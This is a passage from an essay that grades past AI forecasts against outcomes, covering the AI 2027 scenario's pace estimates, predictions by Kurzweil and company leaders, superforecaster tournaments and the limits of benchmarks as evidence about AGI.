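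The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, and these were mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging within each category first, so that computing power counted only once. They argue that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so the amount itself shouldn't dominate the score. That seems right to me, but a critic could defend the simple average.

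Time horizons are either on pace or well behind, depending on which forecast they are compared with. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the model, though the second better tests what readers were told to expect.

The AI Futures Project attributes the low score for AI's uplift to research to a change in its own estimates. After publishing the scenario, it lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original one for early 2025. Suppose the group first put uplift at 1.2 and expected 1.4 by the end of the year, then decided that uplift had really gone from 1.05 to 1.2. That would be no progress from the original starting point, but three quarters of the expected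 gain from the corrected one. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low score mostly reflected this change of mind about the level of uplift, not its rate of growth.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario after six months, which works out to about 83% of the scenario's pace.

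In July, after more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their own estimate of the pace to about 75% of the scenario's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The group uses this pace to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, and the group divides those months by the pace to get new dates.

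| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 70% | Autumn 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the first row to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected chips and staff to grow more slowly. The method stretches every stage by the same factor. But growth in chips and revenue drives the early part of the scenario, while AI improving AI drives the later part, so a delay in the early part needn't delay the later part proportionally.

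Using METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that by November AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, it had been one of the measures furthest behind. Research probably did accelerate a good deal in between, but a swing that large also shows that nobody can measure AI's contribution well.

Most of the scenario's descriptions for 2025 held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents did much better. The clearest miss was about how close the competition would be. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined one American company well ahead of everyone else, including its main Chinese rival, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found the top American companies almost level. Their correction applies only to the gap between American companies, not to the gap with China.

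*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, expected openly available models to fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the essay's one clear miss, with three predictions on track and four undecided. It argues that the miss weakens the essay's view of competition between countries, because a lead in secret models is worth less if anyone can download a strong one.

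People with similar views also misjudged public attention. The AI Digest's forecasters expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, three times the actual share. Some expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm people within the year.

### Individual forecasters

Ray Kurzweil has one of the longest forecasting records. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his past predictions and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged more than half plainly false. Predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten, but the scores probably also differ because Kurzweil graded his own predictions in 2010.

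Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described a world full of chatbots, and many later readers found it remarkably accurate. Some of its precise predictions were too slow. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at about that level in 2022. The story has few numbers, so its accuracy is harder to measure than that of *AI 2027*.

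Company leaders have missed several deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that it would outperform radiologists within five years.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
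- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.

These misses aren't equally bad. Amodei looks early by a year or so, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026. Hinton's prediction was about what AI could do, but the ledger's test was whether it had replaced radiologists. The number of radiologists in America grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so Hinton was wrong to say that people should stop training for the job, though that figure doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

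The only hit in the ledger was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that it would happen. In their 2021 discussion, he gave it a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. Their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85, so Yudkowsky was less wrong, but calling his forecast a hit and Christiano's a miss exaggerates the difference between them.

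Forecasters who choose their own questions can also raise their hit rates by predicting near-certainties, such as that Nvidia will still be selling chips next year. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Without probabilities for the predictions, nobody can tell whether this is a good score.

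### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated the previous eighteen months of AI progress. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and they were off by just a little.

The evidence supports the first part well. The tournament's superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities to what happened, LEAP's panelists underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons, and the AI researchers' forecast of 2054 was the furthest off. The exceptions to "almost everyone" are the AI Digest's forecasters, who were about right on benchmarks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues, who overestimated progress on most measures except revenue. LEAP's time-horizon question is also an exception to Todd's ranking, since its superforecasters expected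 slightly faster progress than its experts did.

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train AI on millions of attempts. The same forecasters might have looked too optimistic if they had been scored on predictions about household robots.

His description of company leaders is more favorable than the one in the ledger. His estimate of their past delays implies that actual waits are one to three times as long as the ones they announce. By that rule, Amodei's January 2025 forecast of AI better than almost everyone at almost everything in two to three years would mean some time between 2027 and 2034. The rule comes from short-range predictions, though, and nobody knows whether it works for predictions about AGI. In an April 2024 interview, Musk predicted something close to AGI by the end of 2025. His miss can't refute the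 rule yet, because tripling that 20-month wait gives April 2029.

### From test scores to AGI

All these results are weaker evidence about AGI than they look. One reason is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job hard, so someone can forecast a score correctly without correctly forecasting when AI will do the job. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, on which the best AI now scores above the human baseline. Its tasks give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments running in parallel.

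The forecasts about the wider economy were less dramatic and more accurate. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while, as most forecasters expected, and there has been no large effect on GDP or employment. This supports people who separate AI's capability from its effects. But a forecast that GDP won't change much over eighteen months is usually right, which is why the tournament's no-change rule did so well. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could have made the same forecast as someone who expects it in 2070.

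Revenue falls between the two. It shows that customers find AI useful enough to pay for, and even optimists underestimated how high it would be. But revenue could keep growing quickly even if AI only helps people work and never replaces them, so it doesn't settle the question of AGI either.

Accuracy over a few years also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Those estimates were about catastrophes, not the date of AGI, but the AI Digest's survey found similarly little correlation between its forecasters' short-run accuracy and the dates they gave for HLMI.

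The tournament's AGI forecasts depended heavily on wording. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. Judging whether such forecasters expect AGI too late therefore requires choosing which of their forecasts to grade.

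The Bostrom question can first be scored in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the five domain experts who answered gave 9%. If he does, both groups will have been badly wrong, with Brier scores of 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group understood AI better.
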